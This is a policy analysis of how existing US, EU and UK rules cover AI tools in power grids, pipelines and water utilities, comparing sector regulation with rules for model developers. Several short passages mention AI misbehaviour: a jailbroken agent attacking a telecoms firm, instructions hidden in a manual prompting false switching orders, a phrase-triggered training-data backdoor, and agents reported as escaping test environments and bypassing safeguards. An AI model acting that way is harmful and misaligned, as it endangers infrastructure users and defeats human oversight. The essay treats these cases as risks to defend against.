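Courts can treat guidance as evidence of what a careful company would have done. In the T.J. Hooper case of 1932, a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Tugs did not generally carry such radios, but the court reasoned that a whole industry could be too slow to adopt a precaution. Somebody injured after a utility let a language model control a substation could make the same argument and cite CISA's warning. Following guidance can also protect companies. Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses a defence to some data-breach lawsuits if their security programmes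 reasonably follow a recognised framework, such as NIST's.

It is uncertain how much weight a court would give the AI principles. Alston & Bird describes measures such as vetting suppliers and keeping an incident response plan as "often recognized as part of a reasonable security program", but one-way data flows for AI have no history of such recognition. After the guidance on AI agents appeared, the law firm Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* (2026) predicted stricter compliance expectations and advised companies to keep "defensible records" of how they reduced risk. Many US utilities' terms of service also limit their liability for outages caused by ordinary negligence.

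The most direct way to make CISA's AI principles binding would be for a regulator to adopt them into law, as PHMSA did with API RP 1130, an oil industry association's "recommended practice" for leak detection. The principles would need some rewriting first, since an inspector cannot easily enforce advice to "consider" or "explore" something.

### Speed, enforcement and CISA's cuts

CISA can publish advice much faster than a regulator can write rules. It published guidance on agents five months after the OT principles. NERC drafted its definitions for virtual machines in 2023, and they take effect in 2028. CISA can also be more specific about technology, because an operator can ignore advice that doesn't suit its equipment.

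However, nobody checks whether operators follow the advice, and operators have a poor record on simpler measures. Attackers hit hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states this year. *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules* (Greig, 2026) reports that much of the affected equipment should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and shared a network with office systems. Companies that have not taken basic precautions such as changing default passwords are unlikely to measure drift in a neural network.

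CISA can issue binding directives to federal civilian agencies, and an industry coalition wants it to issue one on OT. But binding rules do not guarantee compliance either. Starks (2026) reports in *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* that government auditors have found that federal agencies have not carried out the OT security steps already required of them.

Small operators may need help as much as enforcement, but CISA now has less help to give. This year it ended six free assessments in which regional advisers met operators, asked about their defences and used a software tool to produce a report recommending improvements. One assessment covered the risks of relying on suppliers, which would have suited a utility about to buy an AI product.

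Cybersecurity Dive's *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (2026) reports that the agency said it ended the assessments because they duplicated its Cross-Sector Cybersecurity Performance Goals, a list of priorities with its own questionnaire. Jeff Greene, who used to run CISA's cybersecurity division, disagrees, saying companies need both because the assessments measured their current security, while the goals help them decide what to work on. Operators can still run older versions of the assessment software, but without an adviser to interpret the results.

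The practical loss is hard to measure. *CISA Cuts Critical Infrastructure Security Resources* (Alger, 2026) quotes Denis Calderone of the security company Suzu Labs, who notes that no public data show how many operators used the assessments or what they gained. Calderone doubts that regional staff could ever have reached all roughly 50,000 small US water utilities. A new project in Texas offers water companies free vulnerability tests and may expand nationally.

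CISA's wider decline is better documented. The agency has lost about a third of its staff since early 2025 and is recruiting generalists rather than sector specialists, according to *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers* (Geller, 2026). Generalists can move between emergencies, but they will be less able to tell a utility whether an anomaly detector belongs on a protective relay. *This cybersecurity agency is supposed to protect U.S. elections* (Clark and Mannix, 2026) reports that the president's 2027 budget proposal would cut another $700 million and could require 900 more layoffs. A large utility has engineers who can apply the AI principles without CISA's help. A water company with 12 employees probably doesn't, and it is also the least likely to be covered by a binding rule.

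## What the existing rules leave uncovered

An operator can comply with every binding rule and still run a model that nobody has to test. The table shows how far each regime covers the three example tools, assuming the regime applies to the operator.

| Regime | Forecaster | Anomaly detector | Assistant | Must the model be accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NERC's CIP standards | Not covered, unless it feeds automatic dispatch | Partly: covered if it trips equipment, otherwise uncertain | Partly: covered if it commands equipment | No |
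| NERC's operating standards | Not covered | Partly: covered if used in half-hourly grid assessments | Not covered if it only retrieves documents | The company sets its own criteria |
| TSA's pipeline directives | Partly: covered if false forecasts could disrupt deliveries | Covered | Partly: covered if it commands equipment, otherwise unclear | No |
| PHMSA's safety rules | Not covered | Covered, but with software tests only on hazardous-liquid lines | Partly: it cannot replace the controller | Yes, for safety alarms and leak detection |
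| NIS2 | Covered | Covered | Covered | No |
| AI Act, from December 2027 | Probably not covered | Partly: depends on its stated purpose | Partly: the commanding version may be covered | Yes, for high-risk systems |

The forecaster has the least coverage, since only NIS2 clearly applies to it, and mainly to protect it against intruders and outages. For most of the gaps below, a defender of the current rules can argue that another law already applies, but the argument is stronger for some gaps than for others.

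### Models that fail without an attacker

*AI Risks to Critical Infrastructure* (2025), an International Society of Automation briefing based on research by Tim Roxey, NERC's former chief security officer, describes a fictional power outage. Jim, who manages small energy resources for a distribution company, uses a day-ahead forecast to decide how much power an electric vehicle charging station may draw. The forecast is wrong, and Jim accepts a limit that his AI assistant recommends based on it. The cars overload the local line, which disconnects, and the area loses power without any intrusion.

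The briefing also proposes a "bright line" for regulators. In the most critical systems, generative AI could act only through a human, while other machine learning could act alone because engineers can test it. This rule would not have prevented the error in Jim's case. The bad forecast came from a support vector machine, an older kind of model that is not generative, and a human approved the limit, so everyone would have complied with the rule. The fictional investigators suggest checking such decisions against live SCADA readings, which would be more useful. None of the security rules in the table requires that check.

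Stewart and colleagues tried to rank how much harm AI failures could do on the grid. They chose 11 uses of AI, from demand forecasting to energy trading, and considered how each would be affected by ten kinds of attack on machine learning listed by OWASP, a software security non-profit. They judged the consequences on nine criteria, including the size and length of an outage, danger to people, cost, loss of private data, and whether staff could still reason about the system. They then gave each use a colour, from green for the least serious consequences to red for the most serious.

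Predictive maintenance was rated green, fault location orange and autonomous grid control red. False frequency readings could lead an autonomous controller to split the grid or reconnect a line at the wrong moment.

The researchers also rated the consequences of *not* using AI, and the uses ranked in a different order. They rated the consequences high for fault detection, because outages would last longer and dangers such as fallen lines could go unnoticed, but only moderate for autonomous control. Utilities would therefore lose less by going without autonomous control, the use that could do the most harm, which is a good argument for regulating it most strictly.

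The colours are judgements rather than measurements, and they don't show how likely each failure is. Stewart and colleagues warn that a use rated moderate at one company could be high at another. Some descriptions are also in the wrong row, such as a cybersecurity entry that is about thermostats. *TAIGR* (Huffman, 2025) describes another Idaho project as an effort to find and reduce the risks of AI in grid management. That project may eventually provide test results to compare with these judgements.

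The study starts from attacks, as most of the binding rules do, but several of the risks it lists can arise without an attacker. If staff adjust forecasts by hand and the model later trains on their adjustments, it can learn their bias. A maintenance team can similarly teach a model to ignore unusual readings that matter. Access controls don't prevent these problems because everyone involved is authorized to do what they're doing.

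One reply is that the law already penalises bad outcomes, so regulators need not inspect the tool. A transmission operator must keep its lines within their limits whether its forecast was right or wrong, and the cost of running short gives a utility its own reason to check the tool. This works for frequent, minor errors, which a company soon notices. But self-interest may be a weaker check than it seems. Idaho National Laboratory's *Cognito Workbook 2026* (2026) cites data from many industries in which 95% of organisations report little or no measurable return on their AI investments, so many companies pay for tools whose benefits they can't demonstrate.

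Rare errors are a bigger problem for this reply. Stewart and colleagues recommend running a new tool alongside staff for some months and giving it more autonomy only once it meets a target, such as being right 99% of the time. In a 90-day trial, an hourly forecaster would make 2,160 forecasts and could get 21 of them wrong and still meet that target. A trial from April to June would not test the forecaster on the coldest evening in ten years, when a single error could leave a region short of power. The existing rules do leave a gap for the forecaster, and a binding version of CISA's advice to set an error threshold for returning to an older method would close much of it.

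### Errors that nobody has to report

Suppose a vendor sends an authorised but faulty update to an anomaly detector, which then opens several breakers and cuts power to 200,000 homes for three hours. The table compares five reporting rules using this example, with a similar failure on a pipeline for the TSA rule.

| Rule | What counts | Deadline | Would it capture the faulty update? |
|---|---|---|---|
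| CIP-008 | A malicious act or suspicious event that compromises or disrupts a covered system, or attempts to | One hour; end of the next day for attempts | Not once the company rules out an attack |
| TSA's 01 directive | An event that harms or threatens computers or data "without lawful authority" | 24 hours | Possibly, while the cause is unknown |
| CIRCIA (pending) | A substantial cyber incident, or a ransom payment | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransoms | Probably not |
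| NIS2, Article 23 | An incident that causes or could cause severe disruption, financial loss or considerable damage | Early warning in 24 hours, notification in 72, final report a month later | Arguable |
| AI Act, Article 73 | A malfunction of a high-risk system that leads to death or other serious harm | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious and irreversible disruption of infrastructure | Only if the detector is high-risk and the harm is serious enough |

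CIP-008 has the shortest deadlines, and companies must also send updates within seven days of learning something new, according to ReliabilityFirst's *Incident Response and Incident Management* (2020). But the standard produces few reports. Companies reported no qualifying incidents in 2015 or 2016, which led FERC to have NERC widen the definition. NERC still received only one qualifying report for 2025, according to RTO Insider's *CIP-008-6*. The count can't show whether few attacks get through or companies seldom decide that an event qualifies.

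The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), a 2022 law, will extend incident reporting to companies across 16 sectors. CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024 and missed an October 2025 deadline to finish it. The final version went to the White House on October 1, 2026, and was still pending on November 10 (Mascellino, 2026, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*). The law firm Wiley notes that the text is not public and that it is unclear how much CISA has changed (*Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*). Congress fixed the core duties, but the final rule could materially alter their scope, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

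Even a broad version would probably leave out the faulty update, because the statute defines an incident as something that happens without lawful authority, and the vendor had permission. CISA's current form also emphasizes unauthorized acts, and since November it has included questions about malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats. None of these categories fits a bad model update that a utility wanted to report voluntarily.

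The European rules come closer. A company's early warning under NIS2 must indicate whether it suspects a malicious act, which implies that some reportable incidents involve none. But a model that slowly becomes inaccurate probably isn't an incident under NIS2. Under the AI Act, a malfunction can trigger the reporting duty, but the duty covers only high-risk systems, and a three-hour blackout may not count as an "irreversible" disruption. Article 73 of the Act also exempts providers from most of this reporting if other EU law requires equivalent reports from them. A utility that built its own detector could claim that exemption because of NIS2, even if NIS2 did not cover the failure.

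Utilities can reasonably object to another reporting rule because one cyber incident can already require reports to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, as Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* describes. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, says "a lot of attention" has gone into fitting CIRCIA to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026).

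They can also point out that other rules require reports of the harm itself. Under NERC's EOP-004 standard, a large utility must report an uncontrolled loss of at least 300 MW of demand that lasts 15 minutes or more, whatever the cause. At 1.5 kilowatts per home, the outage in the example would barely qualify. PHMSA likewise requires reports of serious pipeline accidents.

The gap is therefore narrower than it appears in the table. These reports may not connect the failure to the model. If 30 other utilities use the same detector, they need to know which version failed. Adding a question to the outage and accident forms about whether a learned model contributed, and which version was running, would provide this information with little extra work. It would not capture near misses, such as a false trip that left no customers without power.

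### One model at many companies

Ten neighbouring utilities each have a forecaster that underestimates demand by 300 MW on one day in a hundred. If their errors are independent, usually only one utility is short at a time, and it can buy power from the others. If all ten use the same model and it fails for all of them on the same day, they are short by 3,000 MW in total and none has power to spare. Each forecaster has the same error rate in both cases, so auditing each utility separately would not reveal the difference. Real errors are never fully independent, because neighbours have similar weather, but using the same model makes them more alike.

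Some suppliers already have a wide reach. Stewart and colleagues report that Itron, which makes smart meters, is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices, so that models can run at the edge of the grid. Dairyland Power, a cooperative, offers its own generative AI service to other rural cooperatives. The researchers warn that AI systems responding the same way at the same time could destabilise voltage or frequency.

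Ordinary software has already failed in this way. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers worldwide. No attacker was involved, and each customer could have assessed CrowdStrike beforehand and still not predicted the failure.

Sector regulators have limited power over such suppliers. According to the International Society of Automation's briefing, their rules typically apply to the companies that own and operate infrastructure, while equipment makers sell to all 16 US sectors, only a few of which have a regulator. In its 2026 audits, FERC counted the plants under one control centre together, but that reasoning rests on shared control and would not cover ten utilities that only read the same forecast.

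Existing European law handles this better but still leaves gaps. NIS2 covers many cloud providers directly and lets authorities assess a whole supply chain, but a security assessment of a supplier may not reveal that ten customers would run short at the same time. The AI Act puts most high-risk duties on the supplier but probably doesn't cover the forecaster.

Requiring utilities to use different models would have drawbacks. A large supplier can afford more testing than ten small utilities, and Stewart and colleagues cite a RAND study which found that operators can make mismatched decisions if only some of them have AI assistance. NERC's BAL-002 standard already requires balancing authorities to prepare reserves for their most severe single contingency, often the loss of the largest generator. A better approach would be for planners to treat the failure of a shared model as another contingency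 and check whether the region could cover 3,000 MW at once. They would first need to know which utilities use which model, and no US grid or pipeline rule appears to require anyone to collect that information.

### Distribution networks and small water utilities

The federal grid standards exclude local distribution, where some of the more autonomous tools are appearing. Entergy Louisiana uses AI with its smart meters to predict transformer failures and help reconfigure the network. Stewart and colleagues report that the system has prevented 536 outages by automatically rerouting power and isolating problems. They don't separate the model's contribution from that of ordinary automatic switches, but the example suggests that distribution companies have good reasons to adopt such tools before rules cover them.

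State commissions regulate the rates and service of investor-owned distributors, and some also set security requirements. Many municipal utilities and cooperatives answer mainly to a town council or to their members. A model that switches local lines could therefore face close scrutiny in one state and very little in another.

US water utilities have fewer cybersecurity duties than large grid companies. A 2018 law requires water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including those to computer systems, and to certify to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) every five years that they have done so. Most community water systems are too small to be covered. In 2023 the EPA tried to have states check cybersecurity during routine inspections of water systems, but withdrew the plan after several states and water associations sued.

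The case for lighter rules is that a small utility's failure harms fewer people and that fixed costs weigh more heavily on it. A company with 12 employees could not maintain the records that the CIP standards require. Unlike most of the grid's security rules, water law also has the advantage of requiring utilities to test their product. If a model sets the chlorine dose too low, the mistake should show up in the required water samples, whether the cause was an intruder, a bad sensor or a badly trained network.

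That answer works well for larger water systems, which must generally measure the disinfectant in treated surface water continuously, but less well for the smallest ones. A system that serves 500 people or fewer may take one sample a day, so a model that went wrong just after the morning sample could underdose the water for almost 24 hours. An independent chlorine sensor with a fixed alarm would detect the error sooner and cost far less than an AI compliance programme.

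The EU has similar gaps. NIS2 usually excludes small companies, and the Commission's draft interpretation of the AI Act excludes operators that no member state has designated as critical. Reducing paperwork for small companies is reasonable, but their size is a poor reason to exempt a tool that can act without a person, particularly if hundreds of small utilities buy that tool from the same vendor.

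### Patch deadlines and faster attackers

CIP-007 sets deadlines for patching medium- and high-impact grid systems. A company must evaluate newly released security patches at least once every 35 days. It then has another 35 days to install each applicable patch or write a plan to reduce the risk in another way. If a vendor releases a patch on March 2, the day after the company's last evaluation, the company can wait until April 5 to evaluate it and until May 10, 69 days after the release, to install it or write the plan.

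A published patch helps attackers as well as defenders, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find the flaw, and AI speeds up that work. The 2026 evidence of AI-assisted attacks is substantial but mostly indirect for the grid. In one case, AI-generated scripts probed Siemens controllers. In another, which Infosecurity Magazine reported in November, a jailbroken AI agent (one whose safety limits had been bypassed) attacked a European telecoms company for two weeks. An attack of that length could begin and end between two patch evaluations under CIP-007. These cases show that attackers are getting faster, but none involves a grid company breached while it waited to evaluate a patch.

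The 35 days are a maximum, so a utility can act sooner, and its firewalls may keep an attacker from reaching the flaw. Patching quickly is also risky in a control room, where a bad patch can stop a plant. CrowdStrike's update caused so much damage partly because so many computers installed it almost at once. Cutting the deadline to three days for every patch would probably cause more outages than it prevented.

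CIP-007 sets the same deadlines for a minor flaw as for one that attackers are already using. A 2021 CISA directive treated flaws under active attack separately, by default giving federal civilian agencies two weeks to fix newly listed ones. NERC could set a similar deadline and let companies isolate a device if they can't patch it safely. Utilities could also evaluate patches much faster than they install them, because software can compare new patches with a utility's inventory every day.

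A faster schedule would not help with flaws that have no patch. For example, an attacker might hide instructions in a manual the assistant reads, causing the assistant to give crews a false switching order. The vendor may have no patch that reliably prevents this, and CIP-007 requires companies to evaluate patches but not every newly discovered weakness. The utility's best protection is to limit what the assistant can do.

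### The nuclear regulator's gap assessment

A regulator can look for gaps like these before an accident exposes them. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) began a review of how its rules apply to AI in June 2023. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the non-profit Southwest Research Institute wrote the assessment. The NRC issued the final report in October 2024.

*AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group* (Dennis, 2025) describes the project's two aims. The first was to assess whether the existing framework suits the unusual features of AI, and the second was to find gaps that might require new or updated regulations, guidance or procedures. Separating these remedies is useful because guidance is usually much quicker to change than a regulation. The NRC discussed the results at public workshops, and an internal working group then considered what guidance to write.

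Nextgov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission to examine more nuanced requirements for AI* (2025) quotes Dennis, a data scientist at the NRC, as saying the current regulations "are fairly flexible enough to adapt to artificial intelligence." The agency still planned to look at more specific requirements, which is consistent with his view because a flexible rule may cover a new tool without making clear what evidence its owner must produce.

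NERC, TSA and PHMSA could each do the same by going through their requirements one at a time and identifying what each assumes about who acts, what counts as a change and how a failure becomes visible. For example, NERC's CIP-004 deadlines for removing access assume a user who can resign or change jobs, and its CIP-010 baseline can miss a new set of model weights. Guidance might be enough for an AI agent's account, but the baseline may need a new standard.

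The NRC's reassuring result may not hold for these agencies. The NRC oversees fewer than 100 power reactors and reviews many safety changes in advance. When nuclear plants replaced circuit boards with small computers, some of the software exceeded 20,000 lines, which some engineers consider the limit for mathematically proving that a program works as designed. According to the International Society of Automation's briefing, plant owners proposed performance testing instead and discussed it with the NRC before the upgrades received final approval. Flexible rules are safer when someone reviews each use in advance. NERC's standards require such a review for remedial action schemes but not for most other software, and the CIP standards apply to far more companies than the NRC's reactor rules do.

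A review by one agency would also miss problems that lie between agencies. Even a thorough review of NERC's standards could overlook the distribution companies they exclude, or a vendor whose model forecasts demand for both a grid operator and a gas pipeline. The agencies would need to do at least part of the review together, starting from a list of tools and suppliers instead of a list of rules.

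## Leaving frontier AI to existing sector regulators

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The US government, and less firmly the British government, would leave these models to the agencies that already regulate each industry. Only a handful of developers make them, and the same model can end up in a grid control room, a hospital and a bank. If the agencies shared a list of suppliers, it would soon lead several of them to the same few companies.

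Under this approach, each existing regulator uses its current powers to govern how companies in its industry use AI. The government creates no AI regulator and passes no general law on how companies build models. NERC and FERC would oversee the use of an AI assistant in a grid control room, and PHMSA would oversee the use of the same assistant in a pipeline control room. None of them would regulate the company that trained the underlying model. Designating AI as critical infrastructure would be a different policy, because it would treat AI developers as a separate sector.

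### Policy in Washington and London

The clearest statement of the US position is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a set of recommendations to Congress published in March. The White House advises that Congress "should not create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". It prefers to rely on existing agencies with subject expertise and on industry-led standards. It also wants Congress to stop states from regulating AI development, because development crosses state lines and affects foreign policy and national security.

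If Congress followed both recommendations, states could not regulate how companies develop frontier models, and the federal government would have no new body to do so. The White House wants security agencies to have the technical capacity to understand these models and to plan for any national security concerns, partly by consulting developers. But it does not ask Congress to let those agencies hold back a model's release.

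The framework creates no legal obligations, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). In June, a Republican and a Democrat in the House drafted a bill that would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group objected that the draft did too little about advanced AI. The new Congress is more willing to regulate, but Londoño (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any law would have to survive a presidential veto. The federal position will therefore probably stay the same for now.

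The administration relies on voluntary commitments from AI developers. When the White House announced an accord with the industry in September, the vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Six companies have since agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

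Britain has no single AI law either, and relies on existing legislation and regulators in fields such as data protection, product safety and competition, according to Business Quarter's *UK leaves door open to further AI regulation* (2026). A government spokesperson warned in September against assuming that this framework would always be enough. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that by October ministers were struggling to agree on how far new rules should go and which risks they should address. That month the government proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would give it broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems, as Smith (2026) describes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*.

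In December, however, Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests of frontier models. Reynolds argued that companies in the United States and China do most of the development, so Britain could lose access to their technology if it passed such a law, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). The government could have a power to test some models without making tests compulsory for all of them, but the two positions leave it unclear how long Britain will rely mainly on its existing regulators.

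### How Ofgem applies the approach to energy

Ofgem, which regulates Great Britain's energy markets and networks, has worked out this approach in more detail than most sector regulators. Ofgem (2024) reported in an April call for input that its initial review had found existing regulation adequate to cover the use of AI. The second edition of its guidance, *Ethical AI use in the energy sector* (2026), reaches much the same conclusion, although Ofgem limits that judgement to its "current understanding" and may change its approach.

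Ofgem's AI guidance adds no new legal duties. Companies must already meet their licence conditions, such as treating customers fairly, and operators of essential services have separate security duties. If AI causes a company to breach one of these obligations, Ofgem will not accept the use of AI as an excuse. It can impose a penalty of up to 10% of turnover, so an energy supplier with annual revenue of £2 billion could have to pay up to £200 million.

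Ofgem's *AI in the energy sector guidance consultation* explains that the regulator turned the five general AI principles the British government had given regulators into four aims for energy: AI should be safe, secure, fair and environmentally sustainable. The guidance then describes good practice for particular uses. It advises companies that use AI for forecasting to work out how accurate a model needs to be, compare it with traditional methods and consider how it could fail. This advice covers the forecaster's main weakness, which nearly all the binding rules in the United States and the EU do not address.

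Ofgem accepts that nobody can fully test or explain an AI system. It therefore asks companies to treat the model as one component of a larger system, and expects the rest of that system to provide much of the reliability. Suppose an AI assistant sends switching orders, one in every 1,000 of which is dangerous, and a separate interlock fails to block one dangerous order in every 10,000. If the two fail independently, one order in 10 million is both dangerous and unblocked. Even if a new version of the model were ten times worse, the figure would be one in a million. A utility can get this protection without knowing how the developer trained the model.

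The trade association Energy UK (2025) complained that Ofgem's draft guidance was too prescriptive, for instance in expecting every organisation to appoint an AI officer. The current edition only asks companies to consider the benefits of appointing one. Other respondents doubted whether the regulatory framework suited AI, and asked what third parties and companies without a licence would have to do. Ofgem says its revisions fully address these issues. The revisions can clarify who should follow the guidance, but guidance can't give Ofgem legal powers over a developer it doesn't regulate.

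### The argument from use

The case for leaving frontier AI to sector regulators has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The harm a model does depends mainly on how people use it.
2. Sector regulators know the uses in their industries.
3. They already have powers to inspect companies and punish them.
4. They can therefore contain the risk.

The assistant is good evidence that use matters, since the same model is far more dangerous when the utility connects it to the breakers than when it only searches manuals. A rule that treated both uses alike would be too strict for searching manuals or too lax for controlling breakers.

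Sector regulators also know things about their industries that a general AI regulator would take years to learn. PHMSA limits pressure surges in pipelines, and NERC requires advance review of remedial action schemes. Neither needed a theory of AI to write these rules, which still apply when the controller is a neural network.

Sector regulators also have the power to inspect and audit operators. TSA can check whether a pipeline operator is following its approved security plan, and in their 2026 audits, FERC staff examined how companies controlled AI tools. A new AI regulator would need to recruit inspectors and gain access to thousands of sites that these agencies already visit. It might also give operators instructions that conflict with existing safety rules.

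All three premises are at least partly true, but the conclusion also depends on a fourth premise, that serious harm from AI passes through a company that some sector regulator supervises and that this company can prevent the harm.

### What an operator cannot see

A developer trains a general-purpose model before any utility, hospital or bank decides how to use it. Ofgem says that a company cannot outsource accountability for its AI, but acknowledges that users may have little influence over the design and depend heavily on what developers tell them. An energy company could therefore be accountable for a flaw it had no practical way to find.

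Suppose somebody tampers with training data so that the model gives dangerous switching advice whenever a request contains a certain phrase, which appears in one request in a million. A utility that tested 10,000 typical requests would have about a 1% chance of seeing the fault. The developer could search the training data for tampering, though it might miss it too. If the developer doesn't look, every customer in every industry has to search for the same flaw with much weaker tools.

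A defender can reply that the interlock would still block most of the dangerous orders. This is true as long as the assistant cannot interfere with the interlock. A forecaster cannot do this, but an agent with a login to the same network might. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the British parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, cites recent incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards. A utility can reduce this risk by keeping the interlock on separate equipment that the agent cannot reach. To judge how much separation is enough, the utility needs to know what the model can do, and the developer is better placed to find that out.

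Some harm also happens before any regulated company buys a model. In July 2026 a model attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, and no industry's regulator was responsible for preventing it. Other harm comes from people outside the regulated industries, such as a criminal who uses a model at home to write scripts that probe industrial controllers. Ofgem can require a network company to defend itself, but its licensing powers don't apply to the criminal, who holds no licence.

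The committee lists ten gaps in British safeguards, most of which concern developers more than users. For example, it says Britain lacks legal powers to access models, controls on how developers use models internally, mandatory incident reporting and a power to stop a dangerous release. A sector regulator could fill part of the reporting gap in its own industry, but it could do little about a model that a developer was still testing.

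### Uneven staff and legal reach

A regulator can understand its industry without understanding frontier models. An engineer who understands pressure surges may not know how to test whether a language model will follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a maintenance manual. Ofgem has an emerging technologies team, and since October 2025 it has run sessions every four months where companies can discuss new uses of AI. CISA, by contrast, is losing staff, and PHMSA appears to have given operators no guidance on AI.

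A central technical body could help all the sector regulators without becoming a regulator itself. The UK AI Security Institute already tests frontier models, and an energy regulator could use its findings instead of building its own laboratory. But if the institute has no legal right to examine a model, which is one of the gaps the committee identified, the arrangement depends on developers' cooperation.

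The limits on regulators' legal reach are harder to fix. Ofgem's largest penalties apply to the companies it regulates. If a faulty model caused a supplier with £2 billion in revenue to breach its licence, the supplier could face a £200 million penalty while the model's developer faced none from Ofgem. The supplier could try to recover the money through its contract with the developer, and Ofgem advises companies to allocate AI risks along the supply chain. But a large frontier developer has little reason to accept unlimited liability for a rural electricity cooperative's AI assistant.

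In the United States, regulatory coverage also varies within a single industry. The federal grid standards, for example, exclude local distribution. A use-based approach would leave such gaps unless Congress or the states filled them, and the White House wants to limit what states may do.

### The AI Act's duties on model developers

The main alternative is horizontal regulation, meaning rules that apply to a technology in every industry. The AI Act includes such rules for general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies can build into their products. These rules are separate from the Act's duties on high-risk systems and apply whether or not a utility's tool is a safety component.

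Article 53 requires a developer to keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and to give that documentation to the authorities on request. The developer must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and must publish a summary of the training data. Free and open-source models are exempt from most of this documentation unless they pose systemic risk.

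Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, roughly those capable enough to cause serious harm on a large scale. A model is presumed to be in this group if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. The developer must test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, then assess and reduce the systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and tampering.

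These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or order its withdrawal, which no energy regulator could do across the whole market.

The table shows how far these duties would help a utility that uses the assistant.

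| What the utility needs to know | What the developer must provide |
|---|---|
| Which tasks the model is meant for, and where it is unreliable | Information for companies that build on the model |
| What kind of data the model learned from | The same information, and a public summary |
| How the model performed in safety tests | Documentation for the authorities on request, with no general duty to show customers |
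| Whether it has caused a serious incident elsewhere | A report to the authorities if the model poses systemic risk, with no express duty to warn every user |
| Whether its behaviour has changed | Updated documentation, with no express duty to notify each utility |

A utility that builds its own assistant on a general-purpose model would receive the developer's information directly, while one that buys a finished assistant would have to get it from the vendor. The facts most useful to a control room, such as test results and incidents at other companies, go first to the authorities. The Commission could make this information far more useful by passing relevant findings to energy regulators, with commercial secrets removed.

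The model duties would not cover the forecaster or the anomaly detector, because both are specialised models that do one job. Sector rules or the high-risk rules would still have to cover them. The model duties also depend largely on the developer placing the model on the EU market, so they might not apply to a model that a company uses only for its own research.

Reynolds's objection applies to this kind of law. Developers might withhold their newest models from a country that regulates them, and one with a small market has little bargaining power. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it declined to release a new model in the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation, though the dispute mainly concerned data protection. The risk is a good reason for countries to coordinate their rules, but it does not show that sector regulators can do the developers' part of the work. The objection is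 also much weaker in the United States, where many of the leading developers are based.

### Resilience at the point of use

Another reply is that sector regulators cannot control developers, but society's defences matter more. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on AI's capabilities. They call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and urge institutional reform.

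This argument suits infrastructure well. A protective relay can isolate a faulty line whether the error came from a frontier model, an old program or a tired operator. Multi-factor authentication makes a stolen password less useful, whatever software the thief used to get it. A law that binds AI developers does little about a copy of a model already on a criminal's computer. These protections still work against models that no regulator can recall, including open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

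Resilience also makes mistakes about AI less harmful. If operators can run without a failed tool, regulators do not have to predict which capability will appear next. Few of the necessary precautions are specific to AI. Ofgem's guidance is based on current capabilities and does not try to anticipate every possible transformation of the energy system. It could still be useful if AI changed faster than Ofgem expected, because the advice to limit permissions and keep an independent safeguard does not depend on a forecast.

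Each operator has to build its own defences, and many small utilities are badly prepared. Correcting a fault in one model may be much cheaper than asking thousands of companies to guard against it. More capable models could also find weaknesses faster than small utilities can repair them. If resilience is neglected, that is a good reason to spend more on it, but not to ignore the source of the risk.

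### Rules for developers and for users

Combining both kinds of rule would assign each company the work it can do. The developer would test what the model can do, protect its weights and report serious faults. The utility would test the finished tool on its own tasks, limit what it can control and keep a way to operate without it. A horizontal authority would supervise the developer, and the energy regulator would supervise the utility.

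Suppose a developer finds that a new version of its model obeys instructions hidden in documents 4% of the time, up from 1%. The developer reports the change to the horizontal authority, which alerts the energy regulator. The regulator then tells utilities to stop letting the assistant send commands until they have tested the new version. If the developer had no duty to report the change, the regulator might first learn of the problem from a false switching order, and a utility with no duty to act on the warning could ignore it.

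Defenders of the US approach can object that two sets of rules cost more and could conflict. The AI Act partly supports this worry, since the Commission is still working out which infrastructure tools count as high-risk. A sensible division would let a utility rely on the developer's tests for the model's general properties and require the utility to test only its own use of the model. That would take less work than the present arrangement, in which every utility is expected to judge a model it cannot inspect.

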